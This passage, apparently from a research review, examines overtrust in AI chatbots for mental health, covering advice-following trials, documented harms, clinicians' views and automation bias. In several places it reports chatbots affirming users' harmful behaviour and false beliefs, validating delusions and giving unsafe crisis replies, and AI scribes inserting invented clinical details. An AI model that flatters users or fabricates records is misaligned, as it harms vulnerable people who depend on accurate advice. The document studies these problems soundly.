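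According to the argument about autonomy, a self-help chatbot lets people feel they are dealing with their problems independently while distracting them from causes such as poverty or a lack of available care. Volpato's participants did trust AI partly because they felt in control of the conversation, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it. Some people may also be right to feel in control. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user with a disability who used ChatGPT to save her limited energy for the people in her life. She said that without it she would not have socialized more and would only have been "more alone and more sad".

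## When people act on wrong or unsafe advice

Most of the harm from overtrust occurs when someone acts on bad advice. Before then, the user can still notice the problem, check the advice against another source, or ask another person about it. Distress and isolation may make all three harder.

### How users miss a mistake

Bad advice from a chatbot is hard to notice because it often comes with good advice. The University of Oxford reported that when members of the British public used chatbots to make medical decisions in an experiment, the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, so participants struggled to identify the best course of action. The man who declined olanzapine faced the same difficulty, since ChatGPT also gave him sensible advice about sleep.

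*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes a study in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five AI models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A frightened or lonely person may well prefer the warmer version, and so get less accurate answers.

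Checking works only if the second source is independent of the first. The man in England checked ChatGPT's answers by asking ChatGPT whether they were correct. Hailey checked constantly, but always with the same chatbot. Other users may see no need to check. Stanford University (2026) describes research published in *Science* in which chatbots affirmed users' behaviour in personal matters even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the agreeable models.

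Isolated people may have no one to ask, and shame can keep people from admitting what their question is. Illness can also turn a person against the people who would object, as when the man stopped listening to his family and doctors.

However, people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad. But this only protects people from advice that sounds poorly reasoned, and language models are good at making weak advice sound reasonable.

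### Can people tell good medical answers from poor ones?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested the first safeguard in three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an American telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Each participant saw ten answers chosen at random from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers.

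In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether their guess was right or wrong.

In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without being told who had written them. They imagined being the patient and said what they would do next. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and the other ratings used a scale from 1 to 5.

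| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

On the first three measures, participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. In the last three rows, the differences between the kinds of answer were not statistically significant.

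The comparison with doctors, which Shekar and colleagues emphasise, is weak evidence of overtrust. The doctors had written short posts for a public forum, some of them hard to follow. Six other physicians rated the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. The comparison between good and poor AI answers is stronger evidence. Participants were nearly as willing to follow the poor answers as the good ones, with a difference of only 0.15 points, or about a seventh of a standard deviation.

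What participants said they would do next is less worrying. After a low-accuracy answer, they were fairly inclined to look for more information and to see a doctor. If they did so, they would catch some of the mistakes they had missed, though some would see a doctor needlessly.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but the doctor label raised trust in the accurate AI answers. It did not measurably raise trust in the inaccurate ones.

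These results have only limited bearing on mental health care. The questions covered general medicine, such as a baby's cough or how to tape an athlete's fingers, and the answers averaged fewer than 50 words, with no conversation. None of the participants were ill or had to face the consequences of the decision. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot. A "low accuracy" answer was also not necessarily dangerous, because an answer could be rated that way if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes".

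According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, about 1,300 people in the UK took part in the Oxford experiment, in which they tried to identify a medical condition and choose what to do, such as calling a GP. Those who talked with one of three chatbots identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. A control group that could use anything else, such as a web search, did just as well.

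Over-reliance is only one possible reason for those wrong choices. Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, so it may have given reasonable advice based on incomplete information. Others may have received the right advice and not followed it. People seeking mental health advice could easily leave out important details too, since they may not realise that sleeping two hours a night is worth mentioning.

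### Following advice after a single conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) examined what people did in their own lives. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

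Eight of the groups discussed their problems with the chatbot, and the ninth talked to it about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether it was told to give practical steps, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details and earlier answers. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed any advice.

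Among participants who discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other instructions made no reliable difference. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite the trial for a figure of "up to 79%", which is higher than the overall result.

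Over-reliance means acting on wrong advice, so the 75.6% of participants who followed the chatbot's advice were not necessarily over-relying on it. Luettgau and colleagues trained a second AI system to detect harmful advice, using ratings by clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors. This system screened every message, and the chatbot rewrote any that it flagged. If all the advice that passed screening was sound, nobody in the trial over-relied on it, and the 24.4% who did not follow it under-relied on it. That conclusion is too strong if, as is likely, much of the advice was neither harmful nor especially good.

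A later review found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one of these messages. At that rate, a million such conversations would expose about 9,600 people to potentially harmful advice. The trial can't show how many of them would act on it, because no participant saw it.

Participants were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, which comes closer to showing overtrust. An AI grader judged the stakes by scoring how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice in each conversation was. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people don't rely less on advice when the possible consequences are greater. A careful person should want more certainty before resigning from a job than before going for a walk. But the trial didn't record whether people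 checked the advice or talked it over before following it, and most of the problems were fairly minor.

People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those who rated their problem as very severe were the least likely, though 62% of them still did. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed it more often than others. These are correlations, and a severe problem is not the same as an illness that impairs judgement. The trial also didn't recruit psychiatric patients.

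Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and daily life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and feel better.

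The advice persuaded people but didn't make them measurably happier than a chat about gardening did. This suggests that participants may have expected too much of the advice, though the researchers didn't ask how much benefit they expected. The result doesn't show that chatbots are useless for mental health, because every group had a conversation and 20 minutes is short compared with the weeks of use in the Therabot and Kai trials. Participants were also told to treat the advice with caution, unlike most everyday users.

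### Replacing therapy, or keeping AI use from the therapist

A chatbot can also do harm without giving bad advice, if it leads people to put off professional care. To show that a chatbot caused the delay, researchers would need to know what those people would have done without it. Most of the available evidence comes from surveys that can't show this.

Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* makes the strongest claim about how many people chatbots support. Sentio, a Californian organisation that trains therapists, ran the survey in which nearly half of AI users with mental health conditions used language models for support. But a chatbot could support more people than any clinic and replace very little treatment, if most of its users either would have had no treatment otherwise or were using it between appointments.

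Many people do seem to use AI alongside therapy. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists in a 2026 American Psychological Association survey had patients who used AI. About a third said that patients used it as a second therapist. Clients surveyed in 2025 by the Berlin therapy platform It's Complicated also wanted AI to supplement therapy, not replace it, according to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*. Their main worry was faulty advice, which 82.4% mentioned. However, It's Complicated's *AI Report 2025* covered only 225 clients and 80 therapists, and people who already have a therapist are the least likely to have replaced one.

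People who aren't in therapy may behave differently. A chatbot replaces professional care only for those who would otherwise have sought that care and could have got it. Some chatbot users may never have needed treatment, and others could not have paid for it.

Concealment is a separate problem, because a patient can attend every session and still follow a chatbot's advice in between without telling the psychologist. The APA figures don't show how common this is. A psychologist with ten patients who use AI counts toward the 77% as soon as one of them mentions it, even if the other nine never do.

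A therapist who doesn't know that a patient uses a chatbot can't correct its advice. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist never had the chance, but the team treating the 19-year-old got it through a peer-support worker he trusted. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, one participant wished that ChatGPT could inform "your own therapist of your actual thoughts" so that the therapist would understand sooner. Other users might stop confiding in a chatbot that did this.

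### Documented harms, hypotheses and allegations

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and graded the kind of evidence in each. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied and doesn't estimate how often something happens. This one deliberately excluded benefits, included work that had not been peer reviewed, and did not assess the quality of individual studies.

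The number of articles about a harm was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Thirty-two articles were purely conceptual and discussed what might go wrong without testing it. Of the 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with invented messages. These tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous reply, but not whether a real person would have believed it, ignored it or closed the app.

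| Possible harm | What researchers have documented | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in a crisis | Chatbots produce them in tests, at rates that vary by model | How often real users receive them, and what they do next |
| Weaker thinking after handing tasks to AI | A few experiments found poorer performance afterwards | Whether the effect lasts or is specific to AI |
| Emotional dependence | Users describe craving and withdrawal; dependence scores go with loneliness, depression and anxiety | Whether chatbots cause it, and whether the questionnaires measure a real disorder |
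| Worsening delusions | Chatbots validated invented delusions in one test, especially subtly worded ones | Whether this causes or prolongs psychosis in patients |
| Suicide | Families and others have made allegations in lawsuits and the press | Whether the chatbot contributed in any given case |

The evidence is strongest for an effect on thinking and schoolwork, which is not a psychiatric harm. Researchers have studied dependence the most, in 36 articles, but most of these measured people only once. In one that followed 3,843 adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a trial with 981 participants, changing how people used a chatbot had no significant effect, but those who chose to use it more fared worse. Both results suggest that distress draws people to chatbots, though they don't rule out that heavy use then makes some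 of them worse.

Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" were conceptual, and the seventh tested simulated users. Unlike such tests, case reports, such as that of the man who declined olanzapine, show a real patient receiving unsafe advice and acting on it.

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced users' suicidal thoughts and so led to their deaths. Diel and colleagues treat these as unadjudicated allegations that do not represent users in general or prove that chatbots caused the deaths. A published transcript may establish what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that the person would otherwise have lived.

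In the British advice trial, about 6 to 8% of participants in each group became noticeably more depressed or anxious over the following weeks, including in the group that had talked about hobbies. Participants who got worse after discussing a painful problem with GPT-4o might have blamed the conversation, but the comparison between groups suggests that most would have got worse anyway. A trial of this kind could still easily miss a harm that affects one person in several thousand.

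### When the alternative is no care

Many people who use chatbots for their mental health have no therapist to turn to instead. For them, the relevant question is whether a chatbot is better than nothing, and warnings about its mistakes may scare them away from the only help they can get. Participants in *A Conditional Companion* wanted stronger safeguards and clear routes to human help, but opposed a ban because it would cut off an important source of support.

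Care is in short supply. The *Annual Member Survey 2026* (2026) by NCPS, a British counselling association, found that 70.9% of members had supported clients who went to private therapy because of delays in the National Health Service. People who can't afford private therapy are left waiting. The efficacy trials also support the objection, since chatbots eased depression more than waiting did.

But some people who use AI have other options. According to the website DistilINFO, 87% of those who used AI for mental health support in the Sentio survey had also had therapy from a person, and nearly three-quarters of that group found AI as good or better. They may not be able to afford therapy now, but they know what it is like. People without a therapist may also have friends, a family doctor, a crisis line or a search engine. In the Oxford experiment, people who relied on such other resources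 made decisions as good as those of people who used a chatbot.

Even for someone with no other help, the benefit depends on how much bad advice they follow. The person in the earlier example followed 72 pieces of sound advice and 15 pieces of unsound advice. If each sound piece does one unit of good and each unsound piece does *h* units of harm, the total benefit is 72 − 15*h*, so the chatbot is better than nothing as long as *h* is below 4.8. If the person learned to reject ten of the unsound pieces, the total would be 72 − 5*h*, and the chatbot would be better than nothing as long as *h* was below 14.4.

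For mild stress, *h* is probably small, because a useless breathing exercise wastes only a few minutes. Refusing a chatbot's help in such cases would often be undertrust. For someone deciding whether to stop an antipsychotic or how to respond to suicidal thoughts, a single mistake could outweigh all the good advice. Such a mistake is more dangerous for someone with no other care, since nobody else is likely to catch it.

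The objection also doesn't apply to some of the most serious cases, because the man who declined olanzapine, the 19-year-old and Sophie Rottenberg all had professional care available.

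## What clinicians think AI can do

Clinicians can often recognise bad advice that a patient would miss, and their willingness to use AI will largely decide whether their services adopt it. In *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health*, Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026) reviewed 35 studies of clinicians’ views, most published since 2024, and found cautious optimism. Clinicians mostly welcomed AI that helped them with their own work while they stayed in charge, but were warier when a system acted more independently or influenced riskier decisions.

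Much of this optimism concerned tools that the clinicians had hardly used. Most had heard of AI, but many had little training in it. Those who had tried ChatGPT had mostly used it to summarise documents, brainstorm or look things up. The studies therefore often record clinicians' expectations of AI rather than their experience with it, as do many surveys of the public. Hudson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians hold back because they feel unprepared to use or check AI, not because they reject it. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and relatively few covered what clinicians know about AI.

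### Paperwork, decisions and treatment

In *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*, Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues (2026) asked 62 US clinicians which uses of AI looked promising for the next two years. The table shows some of their answers as percentages.

| Use of AI | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and billing | 53 | 12 | 35 |
| Documentation | 38 | 39 | 23 |
| Self-help for mild cases | 33 | 34 | 33 |
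| Screening or triage | 30 | 44 | 26 |
| Diagnosis | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| Treatment decisions | 26 | 38 | 36 |
| Chatbots with a licensed clinician involved | 23 | 44 | 33 |
| Chatbots without a licensed clinician | 11 | 79 | 10 |

The clinicians answered between August and November 2024, about two years before the article appeared in September 2026. The authors' affiliations include OPTT Health, a digital health company in Toronto, and they recruited participants partly through mailing lists connected with OPTT. That probably attracted clinicians more interested in technology than most, yet 59% were uncomfortable using AI to help with assessments and treatment planning. With so few participants, small differences between the rows mean little.

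The order of the table roughly follows how much harm a mistake could do, which is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a system. Hudson and colleagues similarly found that clinicians saw promise in software that compiles a patient's records or flags possible risks for them to check, but were more doubtful about AI that diagnoses, responds to crises or talks to patients.

The two sources differ on session notes, however. In the review, documentation was among the most acceptable uses, while Stephenson's participants were evenly split. One reason may be that the survey listed documentation under "ambient listening", software that listens to the session. A therapist may accept AI tidying up a note but not recording a client.

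Other uses may also be riskier than they look. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, surveyed 1,077 people in January and February 2026. About 30% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third never had. Their most common professional use was finding information, learning about a subject and checking facts. People usually look something up because they don't know it well, which makes a plausible mistake hard to spot. The participants rated their competence with generative AI lower than their general digital skills.

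### Psychiatrists, psychotherapists and nurses

The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports an early 2026 survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada. Of these, 20% used AI for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks, while 40% had not used it in their practice. The association corrected these figures in June, after first publishing higher ones for notes and administration.

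Forty per cent of the psychiatrists said AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional approaches, 38% said it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. These figures add up to about 100%, so participants apparently had to choose one answer, although a treatment can be both riskier and more effective.

Most of the psychiatrists thought AI would be useful for treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), but 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders. The trial evidence doesn't fit this order well. CBT chatbots helped more with depression than with anxiety, and Therabot helped with weight concerns about as much as with anxiety. But Therabot's users were only at high risk of an eating disorder, and the psychiatrists may have been thinking of dangerously underweight patients.

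Psychiatrists also distinguished between AI in their own practice and AI in society. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports that half expected AI to worsen the population's mental health and 24% expected AI to improve it.

Psychiatrists seem to have adopted AI more slowly than other doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of 1,692 US physicians from all specialties used AI professionally. At most 60% of the psychiatrists, who were surveyed at almost the same time, had used it in their practice. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the physicians' survey counted any professional use, including summaries of research. Stephenson and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that other doctors judge AI mainly by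 its accuracy, for example in reading scans, while mental health professionals ask whether it will damage the therapeutic alliance.

Counsellors and psychotherapists in Hudson's review were curious about AI as an addition to therapy, but worried about privacy, bias and the loss of human connection. Mental health nurses were more concerned than others that AI cannot understand human experience. Their clinical judgement depends on emotional intelligence and continuing contact with patients, and some questioned whether AI should address patients' clinical needs. Nurses still thought AI could help with planning care, monitoring patients and detecting risk.

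These differences between professions are tentative. Only nine of the 35 studies included nurses, and researchers asked different professions about different tools in different countries. Nurses' apparent views of AI may therefore partly be views of the software used in their particular hospital.

### Trust in their own control

Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 US psychotherapists between January and May 2025 for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. Some participants had AI draft session notes, translate a breathing exercise into Spanish or write a worksheet in plain language. Most saw such tasks as safe because they could easily correct a mistake.

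The therapists' trust depended less on the software than on their own ability to control it, which Kuang and colleagues call the "hand on the wheel" rule. "I trust myself to be a good prompter," said one therapist, who felt comfortable as long as she stayed within her own limits. Another trusted a note-taking app because he could delete the transcript, and said he would distrust it if the company removed that option. A third would not let AI record her sessions because she didn't understand how it gathered and stored the information.

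Being able to delete a transcript gives therapists some control over a client's privacy, but for accurate notes they depend on writing good prompts and checking the output. Checking works well for mistakes that contradict what the therapist remembers, such as the wrong name for a client's sister, but less well for omissions or for interpretations the therapist already favoured.

Kuang and colleagues likewise warn that a therapist may believe she is steering the system while it reinforces her existing assumptions, and that its agreement may feel like confirmation from a colleague. Hailey's attempt to stop ChatGPT flattering her backfired in a similar way.

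A therapist can judge the software correctly and still trust the result too much if she overestimates how many errors she catches. Suppose AI drafts 100 notes, ten of which contain a serious error. A therapist who believes she catches nine in ten errors expects to sign one bad note, but if she catches only six in ten, she signs four. She may never find out, because she doesn't know about the errors she missed. Kuang and colleagues could not measure this in their interviews, because they asked therapists about their control but did not test it. Studies that count clinicians' errors with AI provide better evidence.

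The therapists had much less confidence in other people's use of AI than in their own. Half worried that clients might become too immersed in AI's advice, and one who taught trainees feared that they would never learn to write notes if software did it for them. One participant, however, trusted her clients who were first responders and said that they sometimes knew more than she did about where a tool sent their data. Therapists have training that most clients lack, which may explain some of their greater confidence in themselves, but members of the public also tend to think better of their own use of AI than of other people's.

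Most of the therapists would not let AI do their clinical reasoning. The one who trusted her own ability to prompt AI said she relied on people to understand what was going wrong for a client. But this boundary is hard to keep, since three participants used AI in writing treatment plans and another had considered asking it for a second opinion on a case.

Kuang and colleagues think that therapists were also defending their professional role, accepting help with paperwork because it was marginal to how they saw themselves and resisting help with understanding clients because it was central. If so, their trust in AI depends partly on what they value about their work, and they may not trust it most where it is most reliable. The participants had volunteered for an interview about AI, so they were probably more interested in it than most therapists.

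### How psychologists came to rely on a screening model

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) examines trust in a specific tool in Denmark. The researchers interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online CBT clinic. Each psychologist tried a prototype on four invented patients while thinking aloud.

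The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers and personal details to predict which of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia) is suitable. It makes each prediction 100 times, with small random parts of the network switched off, and plots the spread of the resulting probabilities. A wider spread means a less certain prediction. The screen also shows which answers counted for and against each treatment.

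The psychologists began by making sense of the tool, comparing its explanations with their own reading of the record. They sometimes learned something from this. One fictional patient was difficult to assess because he had low scores on every questionnaire. The model predicted a specific phobia, mainly because he had reported having one, and several psychologists realised they had overlooked that answer.

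One psychologist wanted the whole team to review the patient if the shapes for two treatments overlapped. All five thought it was a serious limitation that the model could not read what patients had written in their own words, because such text can reveal suicidal thoughts or a problem that no questionnaire covers.

In the end, the clinicians decided they would let the model send clear cases to an interview if it checked for suicide risk, but would not let it make a diagnosis. One clinician was less hesitant "as long as it confirms and does not reject". This is reasonable, because a patient who is wrongly rejected may lose treatment, whereas a psychologist still sees anyone wrongly accepted. Another clinician pointed out that needless interviews are also hard on patients, who open up for an hour only to be turned away.

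The psychologists trusted the model more when it agreed with them. One said so, then wondered whether both of them might be wrong. That was possible because Kelly's team had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. The model therefore agreed with them largely because of its training, and it could have learned their habitual mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

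The researchers did not show participants any accuracy figures. On patients held back from training, the model matched the treatment psychologists had chosen 79% of the time, averaged across the four treatments (a balanced accuracy of 0.79). This figure does not measure whether the chosen treatment worked.

A study of five people trying a prototype can't establish how clinicians in general come to trust AI. The interviewers also asked about first impressions of the screen, then explanations, then trust, so the order of the three steps may partly reflect the order of the questions.

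### What clinicians report about patients' use

Clinicians see both good and bad results when patients use chatbots. One therapist in Kuang's study had a client who asked ChatGPT about an argument with his roommate, and it suggested that he apologise. She thought he might have been angry with her if she had said the same thing. Another participant found that clients who had already described their symptoms to ChatGPT came to sessions with their thoughts better organised.

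In the survey of 1,242 psychologists covered in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 77% had patients who used AI. Thirty-nine per cent had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves, and 13% had patients who used it for intimate relationships. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. Thirty-six per cent saw patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% saw patients developing distorted thinking or delusions.

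The last figure, though alarming, is a share of psychologists, not of patients. Suppose each psychologist had 20 patients who regularly talked to chatbots, and the cases were spread at random. Then 15% of psychologists would have at least one patient with such problems if only about one in 120 of these patients were affected.

Many more psychologists expected harm than had seen it. Almost all (97%) said chatbots may reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, and 89% said they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Yet 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93% were concerned about certain patients doing so. A psychologist could hold both views, because a chatbot may suit someone who wants help keeping to a routine but be dangerous for someone with psychosis.

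Other surveys differ widely on how many clinicians have patients who use AI. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) describes a 2026 European survey by It's Complicated, which asked therapists whether any client had talked in a session about using AI. BACP, a British association for counsellors and psychotherapists, surveyed members who work with under-18s. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers 97 responses from a society for people interested in digital care.

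| Survey | Clinicians | Share with patients who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, April 2026 | US psychologists | 77% (any use, including for fun) |
| Balick, November 2026 | European therapists | 72% |
| Vernmark and Andersson, January–February 2026 | Swedish psychologists and students | 45% |
| BACP, November 2025 | British therapists working with under-18s | 38% |
| JMIR Publications, January–February 2026 | Society of Digital Psychiatry members | 33% |

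Differences between the questions explain part of the range, and the number of patients each clinician sees may also contribute. Clinicians who ask about AI will also hear about it more often. The headline of Balick's article says that six in ten clients who use AI for their mental health have not told their therapist, but the text says that six in ten have. Even if the text is correct, four in ten of these clients have not told their therapist, so clinicians' reports underestimate how common AI use is.

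A British figure is even harder to interpret. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026), a Press Association story, reports that practitioners had seen "a 49% rise in the number of patients" using AI for support over 12 months. The figure comes from an October 2026 British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists.

Taken literally, the 49% figure means that for every 100 patients who used AI a year earlier, 149 do so now. To calculate this, the Society would have needed each practitioner to count such patients in both years. Polls more often ask whether practitioners have noticed an increase, and the other figures in the story are shares of practitioners. The 49% may therefore mean that about 97 of the 197 practitioners noticed some rise, perhaps of only one or two patients each. This reading seems likelier,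 but without the wording of the question, the figure is not a reliable measure of growth.

The poll's other results show practitioners' opinions more clearly than they show harm. Seven in ten practitioners were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for support, while 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight and 80% about over-reliance. Oddly, more practitioners had a specific concern than were concerned at all. Perhaps only the concerned practitioners answered the later questions, in which case the 88% would be about 62% of the whole group.

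### How far clinicians are good judges

Clinicians can notice harm that users mistake for help. Therapists told BACP that AI tools had reinforced children's avoidance. A child who is afraid of school may feel much better after a chatbot agrees that staying home is wise, and would probably call the advice helpful, but a therapist knows that avoiding a feared situation tends to keep the fear going. Clinicians may also see the same patient for months, long enough to notice harm that a satisfaction survey would miss.

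But clinicians see only the users who seek care. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for support and it harms 50 of them. If half of those 50 later see a psychologist, but only a tenth of the others do, psychologists will meet 25 harmed users and 95 unharmed ones. The chatbot will seem to harm about one user in five, when it harms one in twenty. Clinicians never meet the people whom a chatbot helped enough that they didn't seek therapy.

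The selection can also hide harm. Some patients conceal their chatbot use, as Sophie Rottenberg did, and people persuaded by a chatbot to avoid treatment may never see a clinician. The clinicians who answer surveys are also self-selected. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited by the American Psychological Association completed its questionnaire, and those with a worrying case to report may have been more likely to respond.

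Limited experience of AI is another reason for caution. In Stephenson's survey, 10 of the 18 clinicians who used AI in their practice were comfortable with it assisting in assessment and treatment planning, compared with 7 of the 43 who did not use it. Using AI may have removed needless fears or made clinicians complacent, or those who were already comfortable with it may have been the first to try it. In Sweden, curiosity predicted psychologists' intention to use AI at work more strongly than expecting it to be useful did. Clinicians who use AI therefore may not be the best judges of it.

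Clinicians may also judge replies differently when they know a machine wrote them, as the trainee psychologists in Pareek and Jain's experiment did. A therapist who says that AI lacks empathy may be right about what a machine can feel, but that opinion is a poor guide to how a client will experience the AI's replies.

Clinicians also have a professional stake in AI. In Stephenson's survey, 36% of clinicians were worried about job stability. Kuang's participants feared that insurers would promote chatbots because they are cheap, though they did not believe a chatbot could do their job as well. Professional bodies may have interests on both sides. A banner on the American Psychological Association's *Editorial Fellow* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of the association's centre for behavioural science and AI. That doesn't show that any of these companies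 influenced the survey.

It is difficult to tell whether clinicians are wary of AI because of the risk to patients or the threat to their own jobs, since both are greatest when AI treats patients. Self-help for mild cases is a better test because it carries less risk but could still take work from therapists. Stephenson's participants were almost as favourable to it (33%) as to automated documentation (38%), which suggests that protecting their jobs was not their only concern. They objected most strongly to chatbots with no clinician involved. The trials give this objection some support, because Therabot and Kai both had people ready to step in.

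## Clinicians' over-reliance on AI and the training meant to prevent it

Clinicians are most willing to use AI when a clinician stays in charge of it. This oversight protects patients only if the clinician notices the system's errors. In experiments on automation bias, mostly in other branches of medicine, clinicians often failed to notice them.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

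*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong automated advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a therapist might start treatment for social phobia because screening software recommends it, even though the client has said he avoids parties only because he might have a panic attack there.

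An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. In a hypothetical case, a client says near the end of a session that his children would be better off without him. The AI-drafted note covers his poor sleep and a dispute with his manager but leaves out the remark, and the therapist approves it while another client waits. A week later, she rereads the note to prepare for the next session, finds nothing about risk, and doesn't ask about suicide. A colleague who took over the case would be even less likely to ask, having never heard the remark.

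AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, can leave things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six of them in primary care, and all six omitted words or content at least once. Scribes can also add false information. ClearHealthCosts (2025) quotes a therapist on the online platform Alma who found that a client's AI-written note mentioned child sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced.

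Some additions by AI scribes are harder to spot. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether a patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked this translation into psychiatric language. But a scribe could write the same phrase when nobody had asked about voices, and the next reader would assume somebody had.

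*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found five kinds of clinically relevant error, but no omissions, when a language model reworded psychiatrists' finished notes for patients. Omissions may therefore be a bigger risk when software summarizes an hour-long conversation than when it rewrites existing text.

Correcting a note also takes more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

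### Advice on antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested automation bias in a psychiatric decision. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry, and asked them to choose a drug for each of 17 invented patients with depression. The clinicians had no help with five of the patients. For each of the other 12, they saw a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model but that the researchers had devised. Eight of these recommendations were good and four were bad.

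Five experts in psychiatric drugs rated the options for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's choice earned the corresponding score. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without help, 0.384 with a good recommendation and 0.299 with a bad one. Only the drop with bad recommendations was statistically significant. Clinicians' confidence stayed between 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5 throughout, so no drop in confidence alerted those whom the advice misled.

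Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can catch mistakes. In this experiment, clinicians scored lowest (0.262) when a bad recommendation came with a list of features from the patient's history that supposedly supported it. The margins of error for the different kinds of explanation overlap, so the list may not have caused the low score, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

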